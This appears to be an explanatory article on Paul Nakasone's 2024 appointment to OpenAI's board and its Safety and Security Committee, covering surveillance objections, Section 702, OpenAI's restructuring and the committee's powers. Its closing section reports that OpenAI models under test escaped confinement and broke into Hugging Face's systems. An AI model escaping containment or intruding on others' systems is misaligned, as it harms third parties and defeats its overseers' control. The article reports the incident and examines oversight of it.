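# Paul Nakasone's appointment to OpenAI's board and safety committee

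## June 2024: who Nakasone is and why OpenAI said it wanted a former NSA director

On 13 June 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, appointed Paul M. Nakasone to its board of directors. Nakasone is a retired US Army general who led both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command until February 2024. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects US government systems, and Cyber Command conducts military operations in computer networks. Nakasone also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which OpenAI had set up sixteen days earlier to advise on safety and security decisions.

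OpenAI said it chose Nakasone for cybersecurity reasons. Critics saw the appointment as a step towards surveillance and military work. The next morning, Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, told people never to trust the company or its products (Roytburg, 2024).

### From Army intelligence to Cyber Command

Nakasone spent most of his career as an intelligence officer. U.S. Army Cyber Command's 2016 biography of Nakasone, then its new commander, lists senior intelligence posts at battalion, division and corps level; assignments in South Korea, Iraq and Afghanistan; and a tour in Kabul as director of intelligence for the coalition's joint command.

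Nakasone's turn to computer networks came in 2008, when the Defense Department discovered an infected flash drive in Afghanistan and malware on both its unclassified and classified networks. He and three colleagues later recounted the episode at a conference covered by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. One of them, Lt. Gen. Stephen Davis, recalled that the department could not say how many computers it had. Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, put the four of them in charge of setting up a new command, and Cyber Command opened in 2010. This is perhaps the episode in Nakasone's record closest to a technology company's problem, because the department relied on its network but had never properly counted the machines on it.

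He then led the Cyber National Mission Force, a unit within Cyber Command, and later the Army's own cyber command. In May 2018 he became head of both the NSA and Cyber Command, which have always shared a leader. Supporters of this arrangement, according to DefenseScoop's *A new era*, say the military acts faster with the NSA's intelligence at hand. Opponents say it gives one person too much power, and that military operations can expose tools spies need to keep hidden. Nakasone held both posts for almost six years, longer than any other head of Cyber Command.

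Under Nakasone, Cyber Command became more aggressive. His doctrine of "persistent engagement" kept US forces in constant contact with adversaries' networks, including by attacking them. The command also sent teams to more than two dozen countries to study foreign hackers' methods and collect new malware, as Martin Matishak described in The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA usher in Haugh as new chief* (2024). In December 2021 Nakasone confirmed that the US military had also acted against ransomware groups, gangs that lock up a victim's data and demand payment, but he would not discuss particular operations. Riley, in *Cyber Command boss acknowledges US military actions against ransomware groups*, pointed to two that the press had already reported: trying to knock out TrickBot, a network of hijacked computers that spread malware, before the 2020 election, and helping to shut down the group REvil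 by redirecting traffic from its website.

His defensive work at the NSA is closer to what OpenAI said it wanted. Nakasone created a Cybersecurity Directorate to give companies timely warnings about vulnerabilities, and it published 27 advisories in 2023. He also oversaw the opening of an unclassified centre near the agency's headquarters where NSA specialists exchange threat information with nearly a thousand companies. In September 2023, nine months before he joined OpenAI's board, he announced an AI Security Center, which the agency placed inside the same unclassified centre. Clark (2023), in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, quoted his warning that foreign adversaries would try to take American advances in AI and corrupt their use.

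He retired on 2 February 2024 after 37 years of service by NSA's (2024) count. In May, Vanderbilt University announced that he would start on 1 June as head of its new Institute of National Security (*Retired General Paul Nakasone named founding director of Institute of National Security*, 2024). He would also be a research professor in engineering and advise the chancellor. The institute's planned work included advising national security leaders on classified and unclassified projects. He had been in that job for twelve days when OpenAI announced his appointment.

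### OpenAI in the spring of 2024

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and in 2024 a nonprofit board still governed its fast-growing business. In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Almost the entire staff threatened to quit. Within days Altman returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair. In March 2024, after an outside investigation, the company declared "full confidence" in Altman and returned him to the board. It was still recruiting directors when Nakasone arrived, as the Associated Press noted in ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*.

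In May the company lost the two people who led its long-term safety research. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist who had voted to remove Altman, announced his departure, and Jan Leike resigned within a day. They had run the "superalignment" team, which sought ways to control AI systems more capable than people before anyone built one. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, according to Lawfare. Leike said on leaving that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Five people familiar with the team's work backed Leike's account to Fortune (2024) and said the shortage had worsened after the November fight over Altman. On 17 May Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research.

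The SSC followed eleven days later, on 28 May. OpenAI (2024) said it would be led by the directors Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The other members were five employees: Aleksander Madry (head of preparedness), Lilian Weng (safety systems), John Schulman (alignment science), Matt Knight (security) and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Six of the nine members, including Altman, worked for the company whose safeguards they were to examine. The committee would also consult outside experts, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin.

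Altman's seat on the committee drew attention at once. In *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, Morris (2024) mistakenly wrote that Altman would lead the group, but correctly identified why people would object: the executive whom departing staff accused of neglecting safety would now help review it. IT Brew (2024), in *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives*, doubted that such a committee would satisfy critics.

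The SSC also had little power. It could make recommendations to the full board but could not hold back a model. Its first task was to evaluate and further develop OpenAI's processes and safeguards over 90 days. The board would then review its recommendations, and the company would publish an update on those it adopted. OpenAI said in the same notice that it had begun training its next frontier model, so the review would run alongside the work it was meant to guide. Nakasone joined a little over two weeks into the 90 days. The committee kept this form until September, when OpenAI removed Altman from it and expanded the committee's powers, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*.

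### The reasons OpenAI gave

In its 13 June announcement, OpenAI (2024) named three things it had to protect and one use of AI that Nakasone could help with.

The first reason OpenAI gave was the need to protect the supercomputers on which it trains its models. An intruder might copy work in progress or tamper with it. OpenAI was already trying to show that it took this risk seriously. That same month, it published an outline of how it secures these machines, which McKay, in *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, called a rare glimpse.

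The next concern was the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing, but anyone who copies the files containing its weights can run it without paying for the training and without the controls that OpenAI places on its own service. Others shared this concern, including Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who had published an interim report on securing model weights in 2023 and then a full one.

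The third item was customer data, meaning what individuals and businesses type or upload. Some companies had already banned ChatGPT at work because they doubted OpenAI could keep it safe, according to a Washington Post report in the Sun Journal.

OpenAI's remaining reason was that it wanted to understand how AI could improve other organizations' security by detecting attacks and responding to them quickly. It gave hospitals, schools and financial institutions as examples of frequent targets. Nakasone's years of fighting ransomware gangs are clearly relevant here, although the tools he used against them belonged to the state.

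Taylor said in the announcement that AI could fulfil its promise only if its makers "securely built and deployed" it. Nakasone said that OpenAI's commitment to its goals closely matched "my own values and experience in public service". He was more specific with the Post, speaking of "safeguarding its innovations while leveraging them to benefit society at large".

As a director, Nakasone could oversee OpenAI's security, but Knight and his staff configured the systems, watched them for intruders and responded when something went wrong. A director can ask what the company has lost in the past and how it would notice a theft today. He can press for money, outside testing and a blunt account of the results. Experience like Nakasone's ought to help most in recognizing evasive answers. A director also votes on the board, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive, though November 2023 had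 shown how badly that power could backfire on the directors who used it. As a private citizen, Nakasone no longer had the authority of his old offices to order an operation against a hacker or task the NSA with finding out who the hacker was.

### What was wrong with OpenAI's security

A security breach that became public three weeks after the appointment is relevant to these reasons. On 4 July the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the version published in The Star, cites two people familiar with the incident who said that the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and houses its AI. Executives told staff at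 a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because nobody had stolen information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI, because they believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

The breach supports OpenAI's case for Nakasone, but it only loosely fits the reasons the company gave. By this account, the hacker did not get access to the training systems, the weights or customer data, the three things OpenAI listed in June. The hacker got know-how, which engineers share in conversation and which is much harder to secure than a file. The executives' handling of the incident is also relevant to the appointment. They decided by themselves that no foreign government was involved and that they did not need to tell the authorities. Judging who is behind an intrusion was a large part of the work of Nakasone's agencies, and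 he had built a centre at the NSA so that companies would share this kind of information. A board that included him would probably have asked harder questions in 2023, but this is a guess, since there is no record of how he viewed the episode.

After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. In early June 2024, shortly before Nakasone's appointment, he said on a podcast that he had found OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against theft of model weights or "key algorithmic secrets" by foreign actors. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* quotes these remarks. OpenAI had dismissed him that spring, and he said his warnings were the reason. The company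 denied this and said it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

A smaller failure surfaced in the same week as the breach, when an engineer, Pedro José Pereira Vieito, showed on 2 July that ChatGPT's Mac app was storing users' conversations unencrypted. Anyone who got into the computer could read them. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) reports that OpenAI fixed the app. Unlike the breach, this failure concerned customer data, but it was an ordinary engineering mistake that a competent review catches before release, without a general's help.

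A theft might not have mattered much in 2024. The Times found little evidence that the AI of the day was a serious national security risk, and Daniela Amodei, president of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told the paper that a theft of the company's latest technology would probably not do great harm. The case for appointing someone like Nakasone therefore rested mostly on the risks of future models. That was reasonable, since defences against a foreign intelligence service take years to build, and OpenAI itself wrote that threats would grow as its models improved.

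### Security is not safety

OpenAI said that the appointment reflected its commitment to "safety and security", and the committee's name uses the same two words, but they refer to different problems. Security, in the sense that OpenAI described in June, means keeping intruders away from the models and the data. Safety, in the sense that Leike and Sutskever had worked on, concerns whether a model follows its makers' intentions when no intruder is involved, and whether they could still control it once it was more capable than they were. Leike called building smarter-than-human machines "an inherently dangerous endeavor", in the Associated Press report that ran as 10News' *Former OpenAI leader says safety has 'taken a backseat to shiny products'*. Security does not address that danger, because a company could guard its weights perfectly and still release a model that deceives its users.

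The problems overlap. A thief who has the weights can remove the good behaviour the developer trained into the model, and an attacker who tampers with training data can make a model misbehave. In his 2023 NSA announcement, Nakasone defined AI security broadly enough to cover some of this, as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". But he immediately turned to vulnerabilities and foreign intelligence threats, and treated the wrong thing as something an enemy caused.

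His appointment therefore addressed Aschenbrenner's concerns directly but did little to address Leike's, since nothing in Nakasone's career involved research into how models behave. The Associated Press wrote that the SSC had "replaced" the disbanded safety team, which overstated their similarity, because the superalignment team did research and the committee gave advice. Still, Leike had also complained about priorities and computing power, and a director doesn't need training in machine learning to ask why a team never received what the company had promised it.

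### Support for the appointment

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Axios in *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* that Nakasone was a "huge get" for OpenAI, given how many options he had after leaving government. He added: "There's nobody in the security community, broadly, that's more respected." Warner's committee had overseen the NSA throughout Nakasone's time there, so the senator knew the work well, though he belonged to the same national security world. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had already given Nakasone a standing ovation at a hearing on 31 January 2024, according to DefenseScoop.

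Besides cybersecurity, Senator Warner mentioned two subjects that OpenAI had not, election security and competition with China, and he praised Nakasone's "very realistic eye" for the challenge that China poses. The Post noted that Nakasone brought long experience of Washington to a company that was building up its government relations and telling policymakers that American AI firms were a bulwark against China. His views suited that work. Asked about AI in a recent interview with the Post, he had said that he wanted American companies to "have the lead in the innovation of this technology". The Post also noted that other technology companies had made similar choices. Amazon had put Keith Alexander, Nakasone's former superior at the NSA, on its board, and the Google division that sells cloud services to governments had retired generals on its own board.

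## June 2024: the objections over surveillance and military use, and the replies

Snowden posted his warning on X on the morning of 14 June 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had "gone full mask-off" and that there was "only one reason" for putting an NSA director on its board, though he did not state the reason. He called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth", words that Roytburg (2024) put in the headline of *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision to put a former NSA director*. He came closer to an argument the next day, writing that AI combined with two decades of accumulated surveillance data would "put truly terrible powers in the hands of an unaccountable few". SOFX's *Edward Snowden Criticizes OpenAI Appointment of Former NSA Director Paul Nakasone* reported nearly 2 million views.

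Matthew Green, a professor of cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, was calmer, predicting that "the biggest application of AI is going to be mass population surveillance". Windows Central quoted his remark alongside Snowden's. Green's prediction could come true regardless of who sat on OpenAI's board.

Snowden had been criticizing OpenAI since at least April 2023, when he complained that it would not give the public access to its training data, models or weights. One reason OpenAI gave for appointing Nakasone was to keep the weights from leaking, so Snowden objected to the job as well as to Nakasone himself. His views also differed from those of the safety researchers who had just left the company. The Decoder's *Edward Snowden warns against ChatGPT and OpenAI* reports that he criticized the "AI safety panic" at a conference in Singapore and said he worried more about people building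 their politics into AI models.

Roytburg's article includes no reply to Snowden from OpenAI or Nakasone. Windows Central contrasted Snowden's post with Nakasone's statement that OpenAI's mission matched his own values, but Nakasone made that statement in the announcement, a day before Snowden's post.

The criticism mixed claims that need separate evidence. Some people feared that Nakasone would give the NSA access to users' data. Others took the appointment as a sign that OpenAI had sided with the security state. In his second post, Snowden raised the broader issue of the power that AI gives to people who already hold surveillance data.

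### Access to users' data

Proving that the appointment gave the NSA access to ChatGPT conversations would require a contract, a technical connection, or testimony from an employee who had heard Nakasone ask for one. Snowden offered none of these. The obvious reply is that directors do not handle user data, so a director who wanted to pass customers' conversations to his old agency would need help from the staff who run the servers.

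A better reply is that the NSA does not need an ally on OpenAI's board, because the law lets it compel a company to help. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, covers the communications of foreigners abroad that pass through American companies. Unlike the rest of the Act, it does not require the government to show a special court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the procedure that replaces this requirement.

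The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification with rules for choosing targets, handling what agencies collect about Americans, and searching the results. The court reviews these rules and either approves them for up to a year or tells the government to fix them, but it does not approve individual targets. The government can then send a company a directive to assist. The company can ask the court to change the directive or set it aside. If the company refuses to comply, the government can ask for a court order, and the court can hold the company in contempt if it disobeys that order.

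Agencies may not target Americans under Section 702, but they collect Americans' messages to and from foreign targets and can search for those messages later. According to Michigan Public (2026), agencies use the provision to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year.

None of this depends on who sits on a company's board, except that a company can choose to fight a directive and its directors can encourage or discourage that. The court's orders are classified, so outsiders would probably not learn for a long time what the company had chosen.

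Less than eight weeks before Nakasone's appointment, Congress renewed Section 702 and widened the range of companies the government can compel. The older definition covered telephone carriers, email and messaging services, companies that store or process data for the public, and other communication providers with access to people's messages. The April 2024 law added "any other service provider" with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or could. The wording comes from the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118-27* (2024). The law exempts hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants.

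The law firm ZwillGen objected that the amendment dropped the word "communication" from the description of a provider and made access to equipment enough to qualify. The government described the change as a narrow fix after the court ruled that it could not compel one type of provider, reportedly a data centre for cloud computing. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University, answered that almost any American business now qualified, since they have phones, computers and wifi routers. It argued that most of them could not pick out one person's messages, so they would have to give the NSA access to the equipment itself.

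The wider definition probably changed little for OpenAI. The company already stored and processed customers' text over the internet, which is close to what the older law described, so the new wording mainly left it less room to argue that it wasn't covered. Both before and after April 2024, a ChatGPT user in Paris could be a lawful target, but an American citizen using it in Chicago could not. Because a chatbot conversation has only one person in it, the NSA would learn about other people mostly from what the target had typed or pasted in.

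Section 702 has since lapsed, on 12 June 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that directives stay binding until they expire. The court took the same view in 2008, when the government asked it to make a company obey a directive issued under an earlier surveillance law that had expired. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Senator Warner, who had praised Nakasone's appointment, wants to renew the law before the new Congress sits. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the same committee, opposes renewal without major reforms. Privacy advocates have long wanted one such reform, a warrant requirement.

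### The record behind the distrust

Snowden's warning carried weight because of the documents he had leaked in 2013. The best known described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained users' messages from companies including Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Section 702 was the legal basis for much of the surveillance he disclosed. Nakasone did not lead the NSA until 2018, but he became a persistent defender of Section 702.

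In an August 2023 interview, published as CSIS's *A Front Row View of the NSA* (2023), Nakasone called Section 702 "perhaps our most important authority". Twelve days after he retired, the Washington Post published *What worries me most after five years as leader of the NSA* (Nakasone, 2024), which he had written while still in office. The blog roundup *Former Head of NSA Joins OpenAI Board* quotes a report that he had written in support of renewal before leaving the agency. The link to OpenAI was easy to draw because he was arguing in February for the power to compel technology companies, Congress extended that power in April, and he joined the board of a technology company in June.

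Nakasone made his case most fully in an undated article from his retirement, *Avoiding Another 9/11*, which called for a "clean" renewal, meaning one without amendments. He argued that the law applies only to foreigners abroad, that all three branches of government oversee it, and that it is a targeted tool and not a means of mass surveillance. It is true that agencies have to pick targets and cannot simply take everything. But no judge approves the individual choices, and critics have complained to Congress that there is too little data on how many Americans' messages the agencies collect along the way. The oversight has a mixed record. In 2022 the court described extensive improper searches of Section 702 data by FBI staff, which shows both that the court was checking and that the rules had not prevented the abuse. (These were the FBI's searches, not the NSA's.)

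His most interesting argument was that a limited power prevents a worse one, because a government without it would overreact in a crisis. Some history supports this. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration collected communications in bulk outside the Act. In June 2026, a few days before Section 702 lapsed, two Republican Senate committee chairs urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

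The NSA's purchases of data are harder to defend on these grounds, because they involved Americans' records and did not go through a court. On 25 January 2024, a week before Nakasone retired, Senator Ron Wyden published documents confirming that the agency bought Americans' internet records from commercial brokers without a warrant. *Wyden Releases Documents Confirming the NSA Buys Americans’ Internet Browsing Records* (2024), from the senator's office, said that such records can reveal which websites people visit and which apps they use. They could show, for example, that someone had sought help after a sexual assault.

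Nakasone himself confirmed the purchases in a letter to Wyden dated 11 December. Fox News quoted him as writing that the data might relate to devices used abroad and, "in certain cases", inside the United States. The agency said that the information was valuable for national security and cybersecurity and that it used such data sparingly, according to Reuters' *US National Security Agency buys web browsing data without warrant, letter shows* (2024).

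It had taken Wyden almost three years to make this public. In his letter to the director of national intelligence, Wyden (2024) wrote that the Defense Department had told his office in March 2021 about the purchases. That May he asked the department to clear the information for publication, and it refused, although the information was unclassified. The department cleared it only after he blocked the nomination of Nakasone's successor. Wyden blamed the department for the delay and did not say what part Nakasone had played.

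Wyden thought the trade was secretive and probably illegal. The Federal Trade Commission had just acted against a broker of phone location data, holding that companies must get people's consent before selling their data to government contractors for national security purposes. Wyden knew of no company that did so. The order covered only location data, but Wyden argued that the same requirement applied to browsing records.

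The NSA's data purchases are more relevant to concerns about OpenAI's board than Section 702, because a company can refuse to sell data, and its directors can influence that decision, whereas a Section 702 directive is compulsory. Wyden's documents concerned data brokers, and he did not accuse any AI company of selling to the NSA. Still, users had some reason to ask how a director who had overseen such purchases would vote if OpenAI ever considered sharing data voluntarily.

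### Military work

The claim that OpenAI was siding with the security state had more evidence in June 2024, though most of it concerned the company rather than Nakasone. OpenAI's usage policy explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses of its products until a revision on 10 January 2024 removed the phrase. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) first reported the change. The new policy still prohibited customers from using the service to harm themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

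OpenAI said it had wanted a clearer document with principles easy to remember. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, would not say whether the rule against harming others excluded military use in general, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems*. OpenAI also gave a more concrete reason, which Army Technology quoted. The company was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure the open source software that critical infrastructure relies on, and it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed this.

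That is a fair reason for amending the ban, but OpenAI could have added an exception for defensive work and kept the rest. By removing the words, it also made room for military uses unrelated to securing software. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called the new language vague and asked how OpenAI meant to enforce it. She found the timing notable, given the use of AI in targeting civilians in Gaza. She also pointed to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in the company and resold its tools. She made these criticisms of the policy five months before OpenAI appointed Nakasone.

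The usual reply to the military objection is that a retired officer has no government authority. Nakasone could not order the Pentagon to buy from OpenAI or order OpenAI to sell. He was also still running the NSA and Cyber Command when OpenAI changed its policy, so he cannot have pushed for the change as a director.

But this reply does not address the objection, which was about why OpenAI chose him. A company that hoped for defence contracts would value a general who had run Cyber Command until four months earlier, but so would a company that only feared hackers, so the appointment does not show which motive was stronger. OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence. Its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon suggests that the critics were right about the company's direction, whatever part Nakasone had in it.

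### AI and data that governments already hold

The danger Snowden described in his post of 15 June is real only if governments hold a great deal of surveillance data, AI makes that data much easier to use, and the people using it face too little control. His argument did not depend on any secret arrangement.

Section 702 and the purchases from brokers are good evidence that the data exists. AI would plausibly make it easier to use, because a language model can read and summarize messages that no analyst would ever have had time to open. Clive Robinson, a commenter on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2024), argued that human labour alone could never sustain an Orwellian surveillance state, but that AI might do the rest of the work.

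The claim that the people in charge are "unaccountable" is more disputable, because the April 2024 law tightened some controls. FBI staff now generally need a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before they search Section 702 data for an American, and the deputy director's approval if the search concerns a politician or a journalist. These approvals work best when searches are few and deliberate, and would be a weaker check on software that continuously sorted through all the data, if the government ever allowed that.

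An agency could try to buy OpenAI's models for surveillance or military work, and OpenAI could agree or refuse, whether or not a former general sat on its board. But the board can decide which customers and uses the company will accept. Nakasone has a vote on that question, and his defence of Section 702 gives some idea of his starting point.

### Former officials on company boards

Defenders of the appointment can also say that such moves are common. The closest comparison is Keith Alexander, who joined Amazon's board in 2020. Alexander was director of the NSA when Snowden leaked its documents, so he had a more direct connection than Nakasone to the surveillance programmes they revealed. Amazon's cloud business also stores data for many other companies. If Nakasone's appointment is proof of a secret deal with the NSA, then Alexander's is too, a conclusion Snowden might well accept.

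The comparison makes Nakasone's appointment less suspicious but does not justify it, because many critics object to the practice itself. One of Schneier's readers recalled the outcry when Dropbox, the file storage company, put former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice on its board in 2014, and predicted that OpenAI would wait for the complaints to pass, as Dropbox had.

Companies have good reasons to want people like Nakasone. Former officials know how foreign intelligence services operate and whom to call in Washington. But the same contacts can give the government influence over the company. A former NSA director may hear informally from old colleagues what the government would like, and may find the request more reasonable than other board members would. This could affect a decision without anyone giving an order or breaking a law, and it would leave little trace. Officials who hope for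 a board seat may also go easy on the industry before they retire, although nobody has produced evidence that Nakasone did.

Another of Schneier's readers, signing as "Boardmember", asked why such people need to be directors. The reader argued that a board is supposed to check a company's executives, and that a company that wants a former official's expertise can hire him as a consultant. OpenAI's safety committee was already consulting Rob Joyce, who had worked under Nakasone at the NSA, so the company did not need to give Nakasone a vote to get advice on foreign hackers. A director can, however, insist on answers in a way that a consultant cannot. Joyce's role also meant that two people from the same agency were advising on OpenAI's security, which would make it easier for them to work together but perhaps harder for either to notice a blind spot they shared.

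The replies offer the least reassurance to users outside the United States. A reader called "Winter" could not see how a former NSA director would increase international customers' trust in their own security. Much of the American debate over Section 702 concerns Americans whose messages the agencies collect while targeting someone else, but the people the law allows them to target are foreigners abroad. A German company deciding whether to upload its contracts to ChatGPT gains little reassurance from hearing that Nakasone has retired or that he never sees customer data, since the NSA could seek the data anyway. That risk existed before his appointment, but the appointment reminded foreign customers of it.

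## September 2024 to December 2026: Nakasone's role on the safety committee

For Nakasone's first three months on the SSC, the committee could only give advice. On 16 September 2024, OpenAI reduced it from about ten members to four outside directors and gave it some power over the release of the company's models. Zico Kolter, who headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had joined OpenAI's board in August, became chair. Nakasone stayed on, along with Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman and Taylor, whom OpenAI had still listed as members when it announced Kolter's arrival, left along with the OpenAI employees on the committee.

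### The o1 review and the new security measures

Under the reform, described in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations of each major model. The committee, "along with the full board", can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with any safety concerns. It also approves the criteria for launching a model and receives reports on monitoring after the release. The wording left unclear whether the committee's four members could stop a release by themselves if Altman and the other directors wanted to go ahead.

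OpenAI gave one example, o1, a model trained to reason through a problem at length before answering. The committee examined the criteria OpenAI used to judge whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of the safety tests. The full board also reviewed the assessment. OpenAI published a "system card" on an early version, o1-preview, covering outsiders' attempts to make the model misbehave, tests for severe risks, and the safeguards OpenAI had added. In its September notice, OpenAI did not disclose what the committee had asked or whether its review changed anything.

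The timing also makes o1 a weak test of the new arrangement. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September. The board resolution setting out the committee's authority dates from 15 September, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company. Altman and the employees were therefore probably still members when the committee reviewed o1-preview.

The same notice gave the results of the 90-day review that the committee had begun in May. On security, OpenAI said it would:

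- divide up internal information further, so that fewer employees could see any one part of it
- hire more people for the teams that watch its systems around the clock
- keep investing in the security of its research and product infrastructure
- consider setting up a centre where AI companies could share information about threats

Dividing up information would have limited the damage in the 2023 breach of the employees' forum. The proposed information-sharing centre resembles the one Nakasone oversaw at the NSA. He may well have suggested it, but OpenAI credited the recommendations to the committee as a whole. OpenAI also gave no staff numbers or deadlines, so outsiders could not check later how much of what was recommended it had done.

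### Two boards after the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to separate its business from the nonprofit, which would then have concentrated on charity. This could have left the SSC with little to oversee. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, objected to the nonprofit losing control of the business. Under the plan that OpenAI completed in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors. The SSC stayed with the Foundation but oversees safety and security at both.

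OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California describe a stronger committee than the company had announced in 2024. The SSC can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the power to halt releases without mentioning the full board's consent. California also required a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The California agreement treats the power to halt releases as one the committee already had, so the 2024 notice may have described it loosely. The September 2024 resolution would settle this, but OpenAI has not published it.

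Nakasone sat on the boards of both the Foundation and the Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists him as a director of the Foundation and explains that all the Foundation's directors except Kolter would also join the Group's board, partly "to avoid fragmented governance". The states had required the committee's chair to stay off the Group's board. Kolter attends its meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors, so Nakasone could also have learned what the business was planning without a vote on that board.

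Dual membership matters most when caution would hurt the business. For example, if the committee wanted another month of tests while a rival was about to launch a similar model, Nakasone would have to judge the delay as a member of the SSC, perhaps just after discussing revenue targets as a director of the Group. To address this conflict, the states required the Group's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Directors who sit on both boards must also attend annual training on their duties to each.

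That rule gives Nakasone good legal protection if he votes for a delay. But it applies only once the directors treat a question as one of safety or security, and many business decisions could be classed either way. For example, a plan to sell a model to a new kind of customer might go to the Group's board as a commercial matter and never reach the SSC.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, also pointed out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that shareholders can remove directors of the Group by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors who found Nakasone too cautious could vote him off the Group's board, though not off the Foundation's or the SSC. This seems unlikely, because the Foundation held 26 percent of the Group at the restructuring. If it opposed the removal, holders of about nine-tenths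 of the remaining shares would have had to support it.

The coalition's concern about the Foundation's own financial interest is harder to dismiss. The Foundation will receive more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and the coalition feared this could lead the committee to favour releasing models quickly. Keeping a director off the Group's board does not reduce that incentive, because the Foundation itself profits.

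### Two formal delays

The best public evidence of how the committee has used its power is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted the transcript, in which Kolter said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

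The committee does have the power to delay models, and it has used that power more often than the two formal requests suggest. Asking for more data is an ordinary way for a board committee to slow a decision without a confrontation. But in his quoted answers, Kolter does not identify the models or say why they were delayed or for how long. A delay could mean a week's wait for a missing test result or a three-month halt over a dangerous capability.

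The absence of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything that was hard for them to accept. The testimony also helped OpenAI, because Musk's side argued that the business had overshadowed the nonprofit, and an active safety committee was evidence against that. The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, and Musk said he would appeal.

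### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their confinement and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. There had been earlier warnings. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity with the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them was unnecessary. The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later.

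OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee its investigation. That is an appropriate job for the committee, but its own role may also need examining. The coalition did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. If management had told the members and they let the tests continue, they share responsibility for what followed. If management had not told them, the briefings on which the committee depends omitted information it badly needed.

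The power to hold back a release did not prevent this damage, because the models caused it before OpenAI had released them. The agreements with the states cover the development of models as well as their release, so testing falls within the committee's remit. But supervising tests takes more continuous attention than approving a launch, and a committee that meets from time to time has to rely on employees to recognize and report warnings.

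This episode was more closely related to Nakasone's field than any other since 2024. OpenAI had appointed him to help keep intruders out, and in this case the intruders were its own models. The company was slow to notice the break-in and to identify who was behind it. It is fair to ask what Nakasone, the committee's only cybersecurity specialist, had done to test the company's monitoring. He may have pressed for improvements that OpenAI had not finished.

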